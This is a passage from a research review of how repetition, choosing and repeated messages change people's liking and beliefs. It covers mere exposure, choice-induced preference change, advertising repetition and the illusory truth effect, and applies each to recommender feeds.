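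There appears to be no multi-laboratory replication of the effect on liking from 2023 to 2026, and no new average that corrects for publication bias. This is surprising because the literature is large: in *Mere exposure effect*, Bornstein and Craver-Lemley count more than 400 published studies. For a related effect, the tendency to find repeated statements truer, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) pooled 182 studies and corrected for the inflated results of small ones in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. For liking, the preregistered brand study is probably the best single guide to the size of the effect in ordinary adults, and its estimate is roughly a tenth of the laboratory average.

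### Initial liking

How much someone likes a thing at first seems to limit how far repeated exposure can change that liking. Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues tested this with smells in *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness* (2015). Forty people came to the laboratory six times, at least a day apart, and sniffed each of seven felt-tip pens once per visit. Two pens smelled unpleasant (cheese and faeces), one smelled of leather, three smelled pleasant (lilac, shampoo and strawberry) and one had no scent. After each sniff, participants rated the pen's pleasantness from 0 to 600.

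By the sixth visit, ratings had risen for lilac, shampoo and the unscented pen. The rise for leather was just short of significant. Ratings did not rise for the unpleasant smells or for strawberry, which people had liked most from the start.

Delplanque and colleagues consider whether strawberry's ratings were already too close to the top of the scale to rise. They conclude that there was room, because the ratings were about 95 points below the maximum on average and the largest gain for any pen was 111. That argument isn't fully convincing, because some participants must have had much less than 95 points left. Everyone also smelled every pen at every visit, so there was no unexposed group to show how ratings would have drifted through practice alone. The odorless pen gained the most, and people also came to rate its smell as stronger, which suggests that some of the change was in how they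 used the scales.

The results for faces in de Zilva's second experiment partly support this. Liking rose most for neutral faces, with a within-person effect of about 0.7, against about 0.3 for both happy and angry faces. But liking for angry faces did rise, whereas liking for unpleasant smells did not. In *The effects of exposure to attractive and unattractive infant faces*, ratings of unattractive babies fell over 25 showings. Delplanque and colleagues cite similarly mixed earlier results, including people who came to like caged snakes more and people who came to dislike unpleasant words more. Repetition seems to increase liking most reliably for things people feel neutral or mildly positive about, while its effect on things they dislike is unsettled.

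### Awareness

For decades, many psychologists believed that mere exposure works without awareness, and perhaps better that way. In a 1992 experiment described by de Zilva and colleagues, people saw some items for 5 milliseconds and others for 500, up to twenty times. They could not recognize the 5-millisecond items, yet repetition increased their liking for those items more than for the others. But in later experiments with exposures of 40 and 400 milliseconds, liking rose only for the items people had seen longest and most often.

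Both designs confound awareness with duration, since the unseen items were also shown for less time. Both also tested awareness afterwards by asking people what they recognized, but someone may notice an item and forget it by the end of the session.

De Zilva and colleagues used continuous flash suppression to separate the two. Participants wore glasses with one red and one green lens, so that each eye could receive a different picture. On some trials, the left eye received a faint outline while bright, changing patterns flashed to the right eye. People usually see only the patterns under these conditions. On other trials, both eyes received the outline. Each trial lasted a second, after which participants reported whether they had seen an outline. The researchers then discarded any item that a participant had seen when it should have been invisible, or missed when it should have been visible.

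The first experiment recruited 1,005 students. They liked outlines slightly more after up to twenty showings, and their liking for unseen outlines did not rise. However, among the 544 students with complete data for both, the difference between seen and unseen outlines was well within the range expected by chance. The second experiment recruited 240 students and used faces instead. Again, liking rose only for the seen faces, and this time the difference between seen and unseen items was statistically reliable, though only 65 students had complete data.

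Flash suppression also failed often. In the first experiment, 36% of students saw at least one item that should have been invisible, and in the second 64% did. A recognition test at the end would not have excluded any of these students, so some earlier "subliminal" effects may have come from people who had glimpsed the items. De Zilva and colleagues caution that flash suppression may block processing at an earlier stage than a very brief flash does, so brief flashes might still produce the exposure effect.

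The evidence on memory supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Van Dessel and colleagues found clear effects on the sorting task only in people who correctly remembered which item had appeared more often. But when they combined their studies, people who thought both items had appeared equally often showed nearly as large an effect as people who remembered correctly. Only people who thought the less frequent item had appeared more often showed no effect.

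People can be aware of an item without knowing that repetition is why it feels pleasant. De Zilva and colleagues report that an earlier experiment found a weaker effect when researchers told people they had seen every test item before, and a stronger effect when researchers told them all the items were new. These results fit the misattribution explanation.

### Spacing

Repetition seems to increase liking more when other items come in between, but the most striking figures probably overstate the difference. *When twice is better than once* (Palumbo, Di Domenico and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments. In the first, 27 younger and 27 older Italians rated nonsense words aloud from 1 to 9. Some words were repeated immediately, others after six other words. At the second showing, liking had risen for 50% of the spaced words and only 4% of the immediate repeats. Spacing also worked better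 in the second experiment, which used unfamiliar faces.

Palumbo and colleagues suggest that people expect an immediate repeat to feel easy to process, so the ease doesn't affect their rating. A spaced repeat surprises them, and they mistake the ease for liking.

The result could instead reflect how well people remember their first rating. Someone who rated a word 5 four seconds ago will probably rate it 5 again. After six other words, they may have forgotten their first rating, and the second may be higher or lower by chance. On a nine-point scale, this random variation alone could raise nearly half the ratings. The published measure counts only the rises, so it can't show whether falls were nearly as common.

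Longer gaps between exposures have not always increased liking either. *Practical Evaluation of Repeated Recommendations in Personalized Music Discovery* (Manolovitz and Ogihara, 2020) describes an older experiment in which people heard new songs either all in one session or at weekly intervals. Liking stayed flat in both groups.

### Change of context

One reason an exposure effect might fail, according to Chow and colleagues, is a small change between the setting where people see a face and the setting where they rate it. In the experiments behind this point, each face or shape appeared repeatedly with a particular nonsense word. Participants later preferred the familiar faces and shapes when the same words accompanied them. Swapping the words or introducing a new one disrupted the preference, even though the faces were just as familiar.

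Follow-up experiments varied how many different words appeared with each face. Repeated exposure increased liking for faces always shown with the same words, when those words were present at the test. It did not increase liking for faces shown with many different words, although all the faces were shown equally often.

If this holds generally, familiarity with a thing in its setting matters more than familiarity with the thing itself, and much of the liking would not carry over to a new setting. The effect would then not fit the usual idea of a preference as something a person keeps from one place to another. The imagined music experiment would also be harder to interpret, because the plain page where listeners make their final choice is a new setting. A null result there could mean that the listeners' taste never changed or that it changed only inside the app.

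### How closely a personalized feed fits

A feed meets several of the conditions for the mere exposure effect. People can see or hear what it presents, other items separate the repetitions, and the app looks much the same every day. A feed is a fairly good exposure experiment for an unknown artist or a new brand, because most people feel neutral about them.

Personalization works against the mere exposure effect, because a recommender mostly selects items it predicts the user will like, and these have the least to gain from repetition. Repetition should do more for unfamiliar items that a service includes to test a user's interest, or that an advertiser pays to promote.

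People also judge items in a feed as they see them, by skipping, liking or scrolling on. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* contrasts research in which people look first and rate later, where repetition tends to raise liking, with research in which they judge the same pictures repeatedly, where ratings tend to fall. Listening to a playlist in the background is closer to the first case, and deciding whether to skip each song is closer to the second.

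The app stays the same each time a listener hears a song, but the songs around it in the queue change every time, and a shop, a concert or a polling station looks nothing like the app. Researchers can't tell from laboratory experiments whether the listener's brain treats the app or the surrounding songs as the context.

Computer scientists who model feeds have sometimes left out these limits. *Ex2Vec* (2023), which presents a recommender model built around mere exposure, criticizes an earlier approach in which every interaction moves a user's tastes a little closer to the item. That approach has no saturation point, so repeated exposure never stops having an effect. It also lets a new interest displace old ones, even though a person can like both.

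Even a very small shift in liking could decide a choice between two unfamiliar candidates when people have nothing else to go on. In *Headlines win elections*, 88 people read neutral to moderately positive news about invented candidates, and 81.8% voted for the candidate who appeared more often. The pattern held even among people who reported paying no attention to the news items. Some of the effect may come from information rather than familiarity, since frequent coverage suggests that a candidate is important and some of the coverage was favourable.

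### Days, weeks and months

Most laboratory experiments end within an hour. Chow's participants began rating five to ten minutes after seeing the last face. Few studies measure retention by collecting a second rating well after the exposures have stopped.

The smell experiment shows that gains can last a few days. Each visit came at least a day after the previous one, typically three, and participants sniffed each pen only once per visit, so the higher ratings on the sixth visit can't be a passing effect of having sniffed the same pen a few minutes earlier. But exposure continued to the end, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly the gains would have faded.

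Another kind of unrewarded training has had longer-lasting effects. In the cue-approach task, people look at a series of pictures and press a button as fast as they can whenever a cue accompanies one. They later tend to choose the cued pictures. *The Cue-Approach Task as a General Mechanism for Long-Term Non-Reinforced Behavioral Change* reports follow-ups with participants who agreed to come back. After about a month, they still chose the cued face 66.8% of the time, against 50% by chance, when they had initially valued both faces highly. For highly valued snacks, the figure was 56.9% after nearly two months, but for snacks they valued less, it was no better than chance. This isn't mere exposure, because people have to respond to the items, but it shows that such training can change choices for weeks without any reward.

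Food offers a test outside the laboratory, since a child who comes to like a vegetable may go on eating it for years. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, a paper on biased online content, cites research in which repeated tastes of fruit and vegetables generally increased young children's preference for them. Tasting should increase liking more readily than looking at a photograph, because food rewards the child with nourishment and each taste teaches the child what the food is like. The gain may therefore be preference discovery, and even if it lasted for months, it would be weak evidence that familiarity alone creates lasting preferences.

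Manolovitz and Ogihara tested repeated exposure in conditions closer to a real feed. They took 30 songs from each of 19 Spotify users' Discover Weekly playlists, which Spotify fills with songs it expects the user to enjoy but not to have heard. Over six weeks, each user received ten of the songs once, ten twice and ten three times, and rated them "like", "neutral" or "don't like" after listening. Of the repeated songs, 263 kept their first rating, 73 rose and 43 fell. Of the 116 repeated songs first rated neutral, 43 ended up liked and 20 disliked.

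Songs that came up only once were not rated a second time, so it is unclear how many ratings would have changed without repetition. The researchers also ranked each week's ten songs and repeated the first, third, fifth and so on. This was meant to balance the groups, but it meant the repeated songs started out ranked slightly higher on average.

A month after the last playlist, users reported returning more often to songs they had received more often. They had also forgotten fewer of those songs. Their first ratings had little to do with which songs they forgot, so repetition may have worked partly by helping them remember titles. Listeners who remember a song's title can look it up again, even if they don't like it any more than they did the first time.

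## How much choosing something changes liking for it

Most services ask people to choose among the things on offer. For example, a music app shows eight albums on its home screen, and the listener taps one. If picking an album makes the listener like it more, and passing over the others makes the listener like them less, then the service can shift tastes without repetition or persuasion, just by deciding which albums appear together.

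Whether a listener chooses or rejects an album depends heavily on the other albums on the screen. A jazz fan will pick a fairly good jazz album over seven metal albums but not over seven better jazz albums, even though the listener chooses freely both times.

### Brehm's procedure

The psychologist Jack Brehm published the standard experiment in 1956, and researchers call it the free-choice paradigm. It has three steps.

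1. Participants rate or rank a set of things. Brehm used household objects, and later researchers have used posters, snacks, jobs and holiday destinations.
2. They choose between two things that they rated about equally.
3. They rate or rank everything again.

Typically the chosen item's rating rises and the rejected item's rating falls. Adding the rise to the fall gives the spreading of alternatives:

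spread = (C₂ − C₁) + (R₁ − R₂)

where C and R are the ratings of the chosen and rejected items, before (1) and after (2) the choice. As Izuma and Murayama (2013) recount in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, researchers have repeated the experiment for decades, with participants including four-year-olds, capuchin monkeys and people with amnesia.

Psychologists have mostly explained the spread in two ways. In Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, a close choice is uncomfortable because the rejected option has good points and the chosen one has bad points, and people ease the discomfort by revising their opinions of both. In Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people infer what they like from what they have done, much as they would infer what a stranger likes. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, give the example of a shopper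 who remembers buying a shampoo but forgets that she was in a rush or that it was on promotion. She concludes that she must like it and buys it again.

If Bem is right, recommender systems could cause many mistakes like this one. People often pick something because it is at the top of the screen, and they probably forget that reason quickly.

### How stable preferences can look like changing ones

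In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen proved that Brehm's procedure can produce a spread even when nobody's preferences change. Their proof needs only three assumptions, all hard to dispute: ratings are right on average, individual ratings contain some error, and people's choices depend at least partly on what they prefer.

Suppose a listener rates two songs from 1 to 10 and gives both a 7. The listener's true values for the songs, meaning the average ratings they would give over many days, are 6.5 and 7.5. The listener then chooses the song they truly prefer. When they rate the songs again, their ratings will, on average, be 6.5 and 7.5.

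| | True value | First rating | Choice | Expected second rating | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song A | 6.5 | 7 | Rejected | 6.5 | −0.5 |
| Song B | 7.5 | 7 | Chosen | 7.5 | +0.5 |

The spread is 1 point even though the listener's taste did not change, because the choice revealed a difference that the first ratings had missed. If the listener picks the better-liked song with probability q, the average spread is q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1), or 2q − 1 points. This is 0.6 points when q is 0.8, and zero when the listener chooses at random.

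Some researchers, including Brehm, used a control group that rated everything twice without choosing. This doesn't solve the problem, because researchers commonly dropped people from the choice group if they chose the item they had ranked lower, as about a quarter of people do. Suppose 100 people rank one poster seventh and another ninth, and choosing has no effect on their rankings. On re-ranking, the 75 who would choose the seventh-ranked poster widen the gap by one place on average, and the 25 who would choose the ninth-ranked one narrow it by three. A control group with both kinds of people shows no average change (0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0). A choice group that excludes the 25 shows the gap widening by one place.

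Worse, the artefact closely resembles what dissonance theory predicts. Izuma and Murayama ran 10,000 simulations of an experiment with 10 people and 80 items, holding every simulated person's true preferences fixed. Difficult choices produced a clear spread and easy choices almost none, as the theory predicts. As dissonance theorists had also predicted, most of the spread came from a fall in the rejected item's rating when both items were attractive, and from a rise in the chosen item's rating when both were unattractive. This happens in the simulation because very high ratings tend to include an upward error and very low ratings a downward one, so the ratings of both items in a pair move back towards the middle.

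The artefact also undermines the finding that people with amnesia show a spread for choices they can't remember, because a choice reveals a preference whether or not the person remembers making it.

Platform data have the same problem, since a click on one of two equally promising videos may only reflect which channel the user already preferred.

### Choices that can't reveal a preference

One remedy is to have people make choices that cannot reflect what they already like. In an experiment that Izuma and Murayama describe, participants believed they were choosing between two holiday destinations that flashed up for two milliseconds, but what flashed up was actually nonsense. Their ratings still rose for the destinations they thought they had picked. When a computer made the choices instead, ratings did not change.

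Another remedy is to measure the artefact and subtract it. A control group rates everything twice and only then chooses. Choosing can't have caused a change that came before it, so any spread that appears between the control group's two ratings must be artefact. Chen and Risen used this design and found a spread in the control group, as their theorem predicted. In their first experiment, people who chose after the first rating but before the second showed no more spread than the control group. In their second, they made the choice more important and meaningful, and the extra spread was just short of significance (p = 0.06).

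This control may subtract too much. In the control group, people choose straight after the second rating, and their moods and whims probably last for some minutes. The same whim could therefore affect both the second rating and the choice, making them agree more closely than they otherwise would. In the ordinary procedure, the choice comes between the two ratings, so it should agree about equally with each.

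### The corrected averages

Izuma and Murayama averaged four results that had been properly corrected for the artefact and found an effect size (d) of 0.26, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.42. An earlier meta-analysis of 18 uncorrected studies had given 0.61, so the artefact may have accounted for more than half of the effect measured in the uncorrected studies.

*Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) pooled 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and found an effect of d = 0.40 (interval 0.32 to 0.49). It found no evidence of publication bias, and several methods of analysis, including a Bayesian one, supported a real effect.

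The two averages may differ only by chance, since the gap of 0.14 is about one and a half times its standard error. The four results also cover few kinds of choice, and two came from Chen and Risen, whose first experiment had found nothing beyond the artefact. Later researchers had time to learn which procedures work best. Researchers also calculate d in different ways for within-person comparisons, which can easily shift an average by 0.14.

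The higher figure may be too high, because the 43 studies had about 51 participants each, and the mere exposure effect looked strong in studies of that size before it shrank in samples of hundreds or thousands. Tests for publication bias mostly check whether small studies report larger effects than big ones, so they work poorly when nearly all the studies are small. Still, these studies are better evidence for a real change in liking than most of the exposure literature. A fair guess is that a difficult choice shifts ratings by 0.2 to 0.4 SD soon afterwards, in experiments where the choice usually has no consequences.

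Researchers also disagree about whether choosing changes ratings of the chosen item or the rejected one. Some experiments with the extra control group have found only a fall in ratings of rejected items, and others only a rise in ratings of chosen ones. The answer would matter to a musician on a streaming service, because listeners pass over most of the albums on any screen.

### Choices with money at stake

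Ratings of imaginary holidays are easy to sway. Alós-Ferrer and Granic tested whether choosing something also changes later choices when people are paid according to what they pick. They preregistered the experiment, and a journal reviewed the plan before they collected data.

The researchers controlled people's choices without deceiving them. Each participant first chose between a target lottery and another that was obviously better or obviously worse. One target offered a 32% chance of £4.70 and otherwise £1.50. Some participants chose it over the same lottery with a 27% chance of £4.70, while others rejected it for a version with a 37% chance. Because the researchers assigned these comparisons at random, whether someone chose the target didn't depend on their attitude to risk.

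After eight such choices, everyone chose between each target and a new lottery that was neither obviously better nor obviously worse. For the target above, the new lottery offered a 38% chance of £3.70 and otherwise £1.70. At the end, a computer picked one of each participant's 16 choices and played it for real money.

Alós-Ferrer and Granic analysed 586 people, after excluding 132 who had picked an obviously worse lottery at least once. On average, people who had earlier chosen the targets picked them 6.05 times out of 8, and people who had rejected them picked them 6.02 times, a difference of 0.4 percentage points per choice (95% interval about −3 to 4 points). The difference was not reliably larger in the four difficult pairs, where a small effect should have been most likely to change people's choices. Another group, who had never seen the targets, picked them 6.06 times, so mere exposure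 had no visible effect either.

The sample was slightly smaller than the 650 people Alós-Ferrer and Granic had calculated they needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2. They could easily have missed a smaller effect, but they would very probably have detected one as large as 0.40.

This result is compatible with the meta-analyses because the choices studied were so different. Nobody feels torn about taking a 32% chance over a 27% chance of the same prize, so dissonance theory predicts no change. Self-perception theory predicts little change, since people know exactly why they chose as they did. Alós-Ferrer and Granic acknowledge that a choice may have to involve a trade-off before it can change preferences. But they did show that choosing without a trade-off isn't enough, at least when the options are precise and the money is real.

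Choices in a feed fall somewhere in between. The options are vague, the stakes are tiny, and people often have no clear reason for their choice, all of which makes a change in liking more plausible. A recommender also tends to make choices difficult by filling the screen with things the user should like about equally. But many choices are as easy as picking the better lottery, such as when only one video on the page is in a language the user understands.

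Autoplay may have less of this effect than a menu, because a listener who lets the service pick the next song hears it without choosing it. In the blind-choice experiment, ratings rose only when people believed they had made the choice themselves.

### Induced compliance

Some of the best-known evidence for dissonance comes from a different procedure, called induced compliance, and the two are easily confused. The researcher asks people to argue against their own position, for example by writing an essay in favour of higher tuition fees. Some people feel free to refuse, and others feel they have to do it. Dissonance theorists expect that the people who felt free to refuse will move further towards the position they argued for, because they can't blame anyone else for the essay.

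In a 2024 replication across 39 laboratories with nearly 5,000 participants, writing an essay arguing against their own views shifted people's attitudes, compared with writing on a neutral subject, but feeling free to refuse made no detectable difference. This weakens the case that cognitive dissonance caused the shift. Participants could also have persuaded themselves with the arguments they wrote. The experiment doesn't directly test whether people come to like what they choose, because participants didn't choose between two things they wanted.

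Feeds seldom require anyone to argue against their own views, so Brehm's procedure is the better guide to them.

### Minutes, weeks and years

Some of the gap in liking between chosen and rejected options seems to appear before the choice is complete and to shrink soon afterwards. In *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, Lee and Holyoak (2023) asked 178 people to rate 100 snacks from "hate" to "love" on a 100-point scale, choose one snack from each of 50 pairs, and then rate all the snacks again. One group clicked on the snack they preferred. Another group rated both snacks on sliders while both were on screen, and the higher rating counted as the choice. The third group used the sliders and then clicked on their choice.

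| How people chose | Spread at the moment of choice | Spread in the final ratings | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking | Not measured | 2.1 points | |
| Sliders, then clicking | 4.0 points | 2.1 points | About 53% |
| Sliders only | 6.5 points | 2.2 points | About 34% |

Lee and Holyoak conclude that people exaggerate the difference between two options while deciding, which makes the decision easier, and that the exaggeration then shrinks. Part of this apparent shrinkage may be noise. In the sliders-only group, a snack could count as the chosen one because the participant dragged its slider a little too far, and that error would disappear at the next rating. Lee and Holyoak also report correlations of −0.50 and −0.43 between the spread during the choice and the change afterwards, but three equally noisy ratings would give a correlation of about −0.5 even if the snacks' true values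 never changed.

The researchers used simulations to check that the artefact alone couldn't explain their results, but the change that remained at the end was only about 2 points out of 100. If people refine their opinions while they compare the options, as Lee and Holyoak believe, some of that change comes from thinking harder about snacks they already had a taste for, which would be closer to discovering a preference than to forming a new one.

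Results over longer periods conflict. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes two early experiments. When people chose between books, the spread held steady for 30 minutes. When people chose between jobs, there was no spread immediately, a reversed spread after 4 minutes (perhaps from regret), the usual spread after 15 minutes, and none after 90. Lee and Holyoak cite later research in which the spread shrank either within 15 minutes, when people did other tasks in between, or over about 10 days.

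Choice blindness experiments can also test how long the effect of choosing lasts. In these experiments, the experimenter secretly swaps what a person chose, and many people fail to notice and then explain why they made a choice they never made. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports a version run in Singapore with photographs of faces. Two weeks later, neither the participants' choices nor the swaps had a detectable effect on how attractive they rated the faces.

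*Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?* (Sharot, Fleming and colleagues, 2012) claims that choosing something can change how much people like it for years. The study analysed 39 students, who rated 80 holiday destinations from 1 to 6. Nineteen then chose between pairs of destinations, while a computer chose at random for the other twenty. Everyone rated the destinations again a few minutes later, and 18 students, nine from each group, rated them a third time after two and a half to three years.

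Students who had chosen for themselves gave higher ratings to the destinations they had picked in difficult choices, both on the day and years later. The within-person effects, calculated from the published statistics, are about 1.2 on the day and 0.9 at the follow-up. But with nine people, the second figure has a 95% interval from roughly 0.1 to 1.7. The computer's choices had no effect on ratings.

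To measure the artefact, Sharot and colleagues asked the students in the computer group to make their own choices at the end of the study, about three years after the first session. These choices correlated with which ratings had risen during the first session, though they can't have caused the rise. On the day of that session, ratings still rose significantly more among the students who had chosen freely than in the computer group. But Izuma and Murayama point out that Sharot and colleagues report no such difference for the ratings years later. They also doubt that choices made three years apart are equally noisy, as the comparison requires.

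Persistence is weak evidence here in any case. The artefact arises because one destination was always better liked than the other, and that difference would still be there after three years unless tastes had drifted. A lasting spread is therefore just what stable preferences and noisy ratings would produce. One odd finding points to noise as well. After easy choices, ratings of chosen destinations had fallen years later and ratings of rejected ones had risen, as one would expect if the first ratings had been a little too extreme. (Sharot and colleagues advise caution about this result, which they had not predicted.)

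In daily life people usually consume what they choose, but they did not in any of these experiments. Sharot and colleagues cite a 1971 study in which experience with the chosen option reduced its inflated rating, while the rejected option's rating stayed low. If this is typical, a listener who picks an album soon learns whether it is any good, and the boost from choosing it fades. Their lower ratings of the albums they passed over remain uncorrected because they don't listen to them. Economists expect the same asymmetry in preference discovery.

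### From one choice to the next

A single choice has a small and possibly brief effect, but people on a platform choose thousands of times. Hornsby and Love (2020), in *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time*, built a model in which each choice makes similar choices more likely. It describes every option by its attributes, such as a beer's taste and branding, and describes a person by an ideal point p in the same space. The appeal of option i is

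aᵢ = −γ √( Σⱼ wⱼ (oᵢⱼ − pⱼ)² )

where oᵢⱼ is the option's value on attribute j, wⱼ is how much attention the person pays to that attribute, and γ sets how strongly distance counts. Options closer to the ideal point are more appealing, and the person chooses option i with probability exp(aᵢ)/Σₖ exp(aₖ). After each choice, p and w shift slightly in whatever direction would have made that choice more probable.

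In Hornsby and Love's simulation, two types of beer tasted the same but differed in branding, and the simulated drinker started with no preference between them. The first few choices were arbitrary, but after 10,000 choices the drinker strongly favoured one type and paid more attention to branding, the only difference between the two. The simulation shows how a preference could grow from arbitrary choices, but not that real preferences do grow this way, because Hornsby and Love built the self-reinforcement into the model and chose the learning rate themselves.

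They also tested whether a choice affects more than the chosen item, which the mere exposure experiments left largely open. In one experiment, people designed a toy robot and then preferred unfamiliar patterns that turned out to be on its back. In another, people chose between two political candidates on trivial grounds, such as whether the candidate liked cats or dogs. They were more likely to agree with a policy view that their candidate later revealed. This happened with both left-wing and right-wing views, so political differences between cat lovers and dog lovers can't explain it.

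The election result may involve belief more than preference. Someone without a firm view on trade may reasonably give some weight to the opinion of a candidate they have just backed. They may also just want to sound consistent a minute after voting.

### Shoppers who stick with what they know

The largest body of data comes from an analysis of 283,000 British supermarket shoppers, which Hornsby and Love discuss. It found that the more times in a row people had bought a product, the less likely they were to try an alternative. According to Daily Research News Online, the products were beer, bread, coffee, toilet paper, detergent and yogurt. Thousands of the shoppers also received coupons, and those who had recently switched brands were twice as likely to use one to try something new. In laboratory games with money prizes, by contrast, people become more willing to explore the longer they have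 stuck with one option.

Hornsby and Love take this as a sign that choices reinforce themselves. The pattern could also arise with fixed tastes, for much the same reason as the artefact in Brehm's procedure. Suppose half the coffees a shopper tries suit them and half don't. The shopper switches away from a suitable coffee 10% of the time and from an unsuitable one 50% of the time, and these rates never change. Averaged over all coffees, the chance of switching after the first purchase is 30%. After five repeat purchases it is 12%, because nearly all the coffees the shopper has bought that many times in a row are ones that suit them. The coupon result has the same weakness, since people who have just switched are more likely to still be looking for something they like.

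The shopping data are also evidence against a steady narrowing of tastes. Shoppers tried new products as often in the last two and a half years of the data as in the first two and a half. If each purchase had made people permanently a little less willing to try new products, exploration should have declined. Bradley Love told Research Live in *When people are willing to try new products* that the cycle seems to reset once people break it, perhaps because a product is out of stock, and that they then explore more.

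A shopper who always grabs the same detergent may also just have no wish to spend time thinking about detergent.

### Repeated actions

Laboratory tasks can lead people to choose one option more often than another that pays equally well. In *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making* (2025), Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel ran nine such tasks with 351 people and reanalysed six older datasets with 350 more. In a typical task, people repeatedly chose between abstract pictures that paid out small sums. Pictures A and C each paid 70% of the time, but A appeared with B, which paid 50% of the time, while C appeared with D, which paid 20% of the time. D is easy to spot as the worse option, so people can settle on C sooner and choose it more often than A. After a three-minute break, they chose between A and C for the first time.

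Wagner and colleagues found that across the tasks, people tended to favour the options they had chosen more often, and also valued them more highly and with less uncertainty. Their model adds a repetition bias b for each option to what a person has learned about rewards. Choosing an option raises its bias by η(1 − b), and passing it over lowers its bias by ηb, where η is the learning rate. If η is 0.1, ten choices in a row raise the bias from 0 to 0.65, and then passing the option over ten times lowers it to 0.23. Combined with ordinary learning from rewards, this rule explained people's choices better than the rival models that Wagner and colleagues tested.

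A recommender could build up such a bias without changing how much enjoyment anyone gets from a song. It would only have to keep showing one decent option beside poor ones, so that people pick it repeatedly.

But people mostly decided for themselves how often to choose each picture. Someone who already liked C would choose it more often and also rate it higher. Wagner and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing options with equal rewards, and in one task they showed one pair 50 times and the other 30 times. They did not preregister the study. Their value ratings also measured people's beliefs about how often each picture gave a reward, rather than how much they liked it.

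Legler, Cuevas Rivera and colleagues (2025) found a similar bias in *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task*. Their 70 participants tended to repeat sequences of actions they had performed often, more than the rewards could explain. This tendency fits the definition of a habit at least as well as that of a preference. The A-and-C comparison is somewhat better evidence of preference, because people had never seen that pair and couldn't simply repeat an old response. But that comparison came only three minutes after the training, so it doesn't show whether the bias would last until the next day.

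## Repeated messages: advertisements, claims and biased search results

The nonsense words, outlines and faces in the exposure experiments contained no claims, but much of what a feed repeats does, including adverts, headlines and posts about politicians. The first time someone reads that a coffee company roasts its beans to order, they learn something about the coffee that they could not learn from its logo. Reading it nine more times may make them surer that it is true. They may then buy the coffee because of this belief, even though their taste in coffee has not changed.

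Feeds also seldom repeat a message word for word. A user might see ten posts that each make a different accusation against a politician, and each could reasonably lower their opinion a little further. Researchers use "repetition" both for this and for showing one message ten times. The largest effects come from series of similar messages, where the effect of new information is hard to separate from the effect of familiarity.

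### Advertisements

*Advertising Repetition* (Schmidt and Eisend, 2015) pooled experiments on how often people see an advert. Attitudes were most favourable at about ten exposures. Liking for items that carry no message tends to level off at roughly the same point. Recall rose linearly and had not levelled off by the eighth exposure. Repeated adverts may therefore work partly through memory, since shoppers can only ask for a brand if they remember its name.

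Sales are a harder test than attitudes. Korkames, Stanley and Stremersch (2025), in *Meta-analysis of advertising effectiveness*, combined 538 estimates of advertising elasticity, the percentage change in sales when advertising rises by 1%. After correcting for publication bias and other distortions, they estimated an average elasticity of 0.0008 in the short term and 0.03 in the long term.

If the elasticity e is constant, multiplying advertising by k multiplies sales by kᵉ. With a long-term elasticity of 0.03, doubling the advertising budget raises sales by about 2.1% in the long term (2^0.03 = 1.021). In the short term, it raises them by less than 0.1%. Returns diminish quickly, and a company that goes from ten units of advertising to eleven gains about 0.3% in long-term sales. Under highly favourable conditions the elasticity approaches 0.10, and doubling the budget would raise sales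 by about 7%.

These figures are less than a fifth of what earlier meta-analyses found. The estimates come from statistical models of past sales. Companies tend to advertise more when they already expect to sell more, so the estimated effect of adverts can easily include sales that would have happened anyway. The corrected averages are closer to the results of randomized trials. Korkames and colleagues also found the highest elasticity for internet advertising, which could mean that targeting works, or that targeted adverts reach people who were about to buy.

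An elasticity doesn't show how fast the effect of an advert fades. Models of this decay commonly assume that a fixed share λ of the effect carries over from one period to the next. An immediate effect of β then adds up to β/(1 − λ) in the long run, which is twice the immediate effect if λ is 0.5. For the short-term average of 0.0008 to grow into the long-term average of 0.03, λ would have to be about 0.97, and half the effect would remain after 26 periods. That decay seems too slow if the periods are months. More likely, the two averages draw on different estimates, and the short-term one is too close to zero to give a reliable ratio.

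*The Effectiveness of Advertising* (2016) reports a much larger figure, an average effect size of 0.2 across 324 results from 44 earlier meta-analyses. But that average mixes different kinds of outcome and isn't an elasticity, so it doesn't contradict the smaller figure. Neither number measures preference, because an advert can sell coffee by telling people that it exists or is on offer this week.

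### Repeated claims

People tend to judge a statement as truer if they have encountered it before. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. Zajdler and Schnuerch (2026) describe the usual test in *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*. Participants read a set of statements, often while doing a task unrelated to truth, such as rating how interesting each one is. Minutes, days or weeks later, they judge the truth of a second list, half of which they have already seen. The effect is the difference between the truth ratings of old and new statements.

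Lynn Hasher and two colleagues published the first such experiment in 1977. Students rated the truth of plausible trivia statements in three sessions two weeks apart. The average rating for repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, while ratings of statements that appeared only once stayed flat.

Ye and colleagues estimated a bias-corrected average effect of 0.37 (95% interval 0.30 to 0.44) in a meta-analysis covering 31,184 participants. Apart from one result with faces, the large mere exposure experiments found much smaller effects on liking. Only 43 of the 182 studies in the meta-analysis had a low risk of bias, mostly because the others had not preregistered their plans. Nearly all the estimates also come from people who judged old and new statements side by side, which may sharpen the contrast between them.

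The average for news headlines was only 0.17, with an interval that barely excludes zero. Ye and colleagues suggest that people may read social media content more warily than trivia, and that researchers chose many of the headlines without checking that they were ambiguous. In *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, repeating headlines raised their perceived truth by just 0.08 to 0.10, and one increase narrowly missed statistical significance. Telling participants that a detail was true raised their belief in it by at least 1.15, more than ten times as much. Part of that gain faded, more over a month than over a week.

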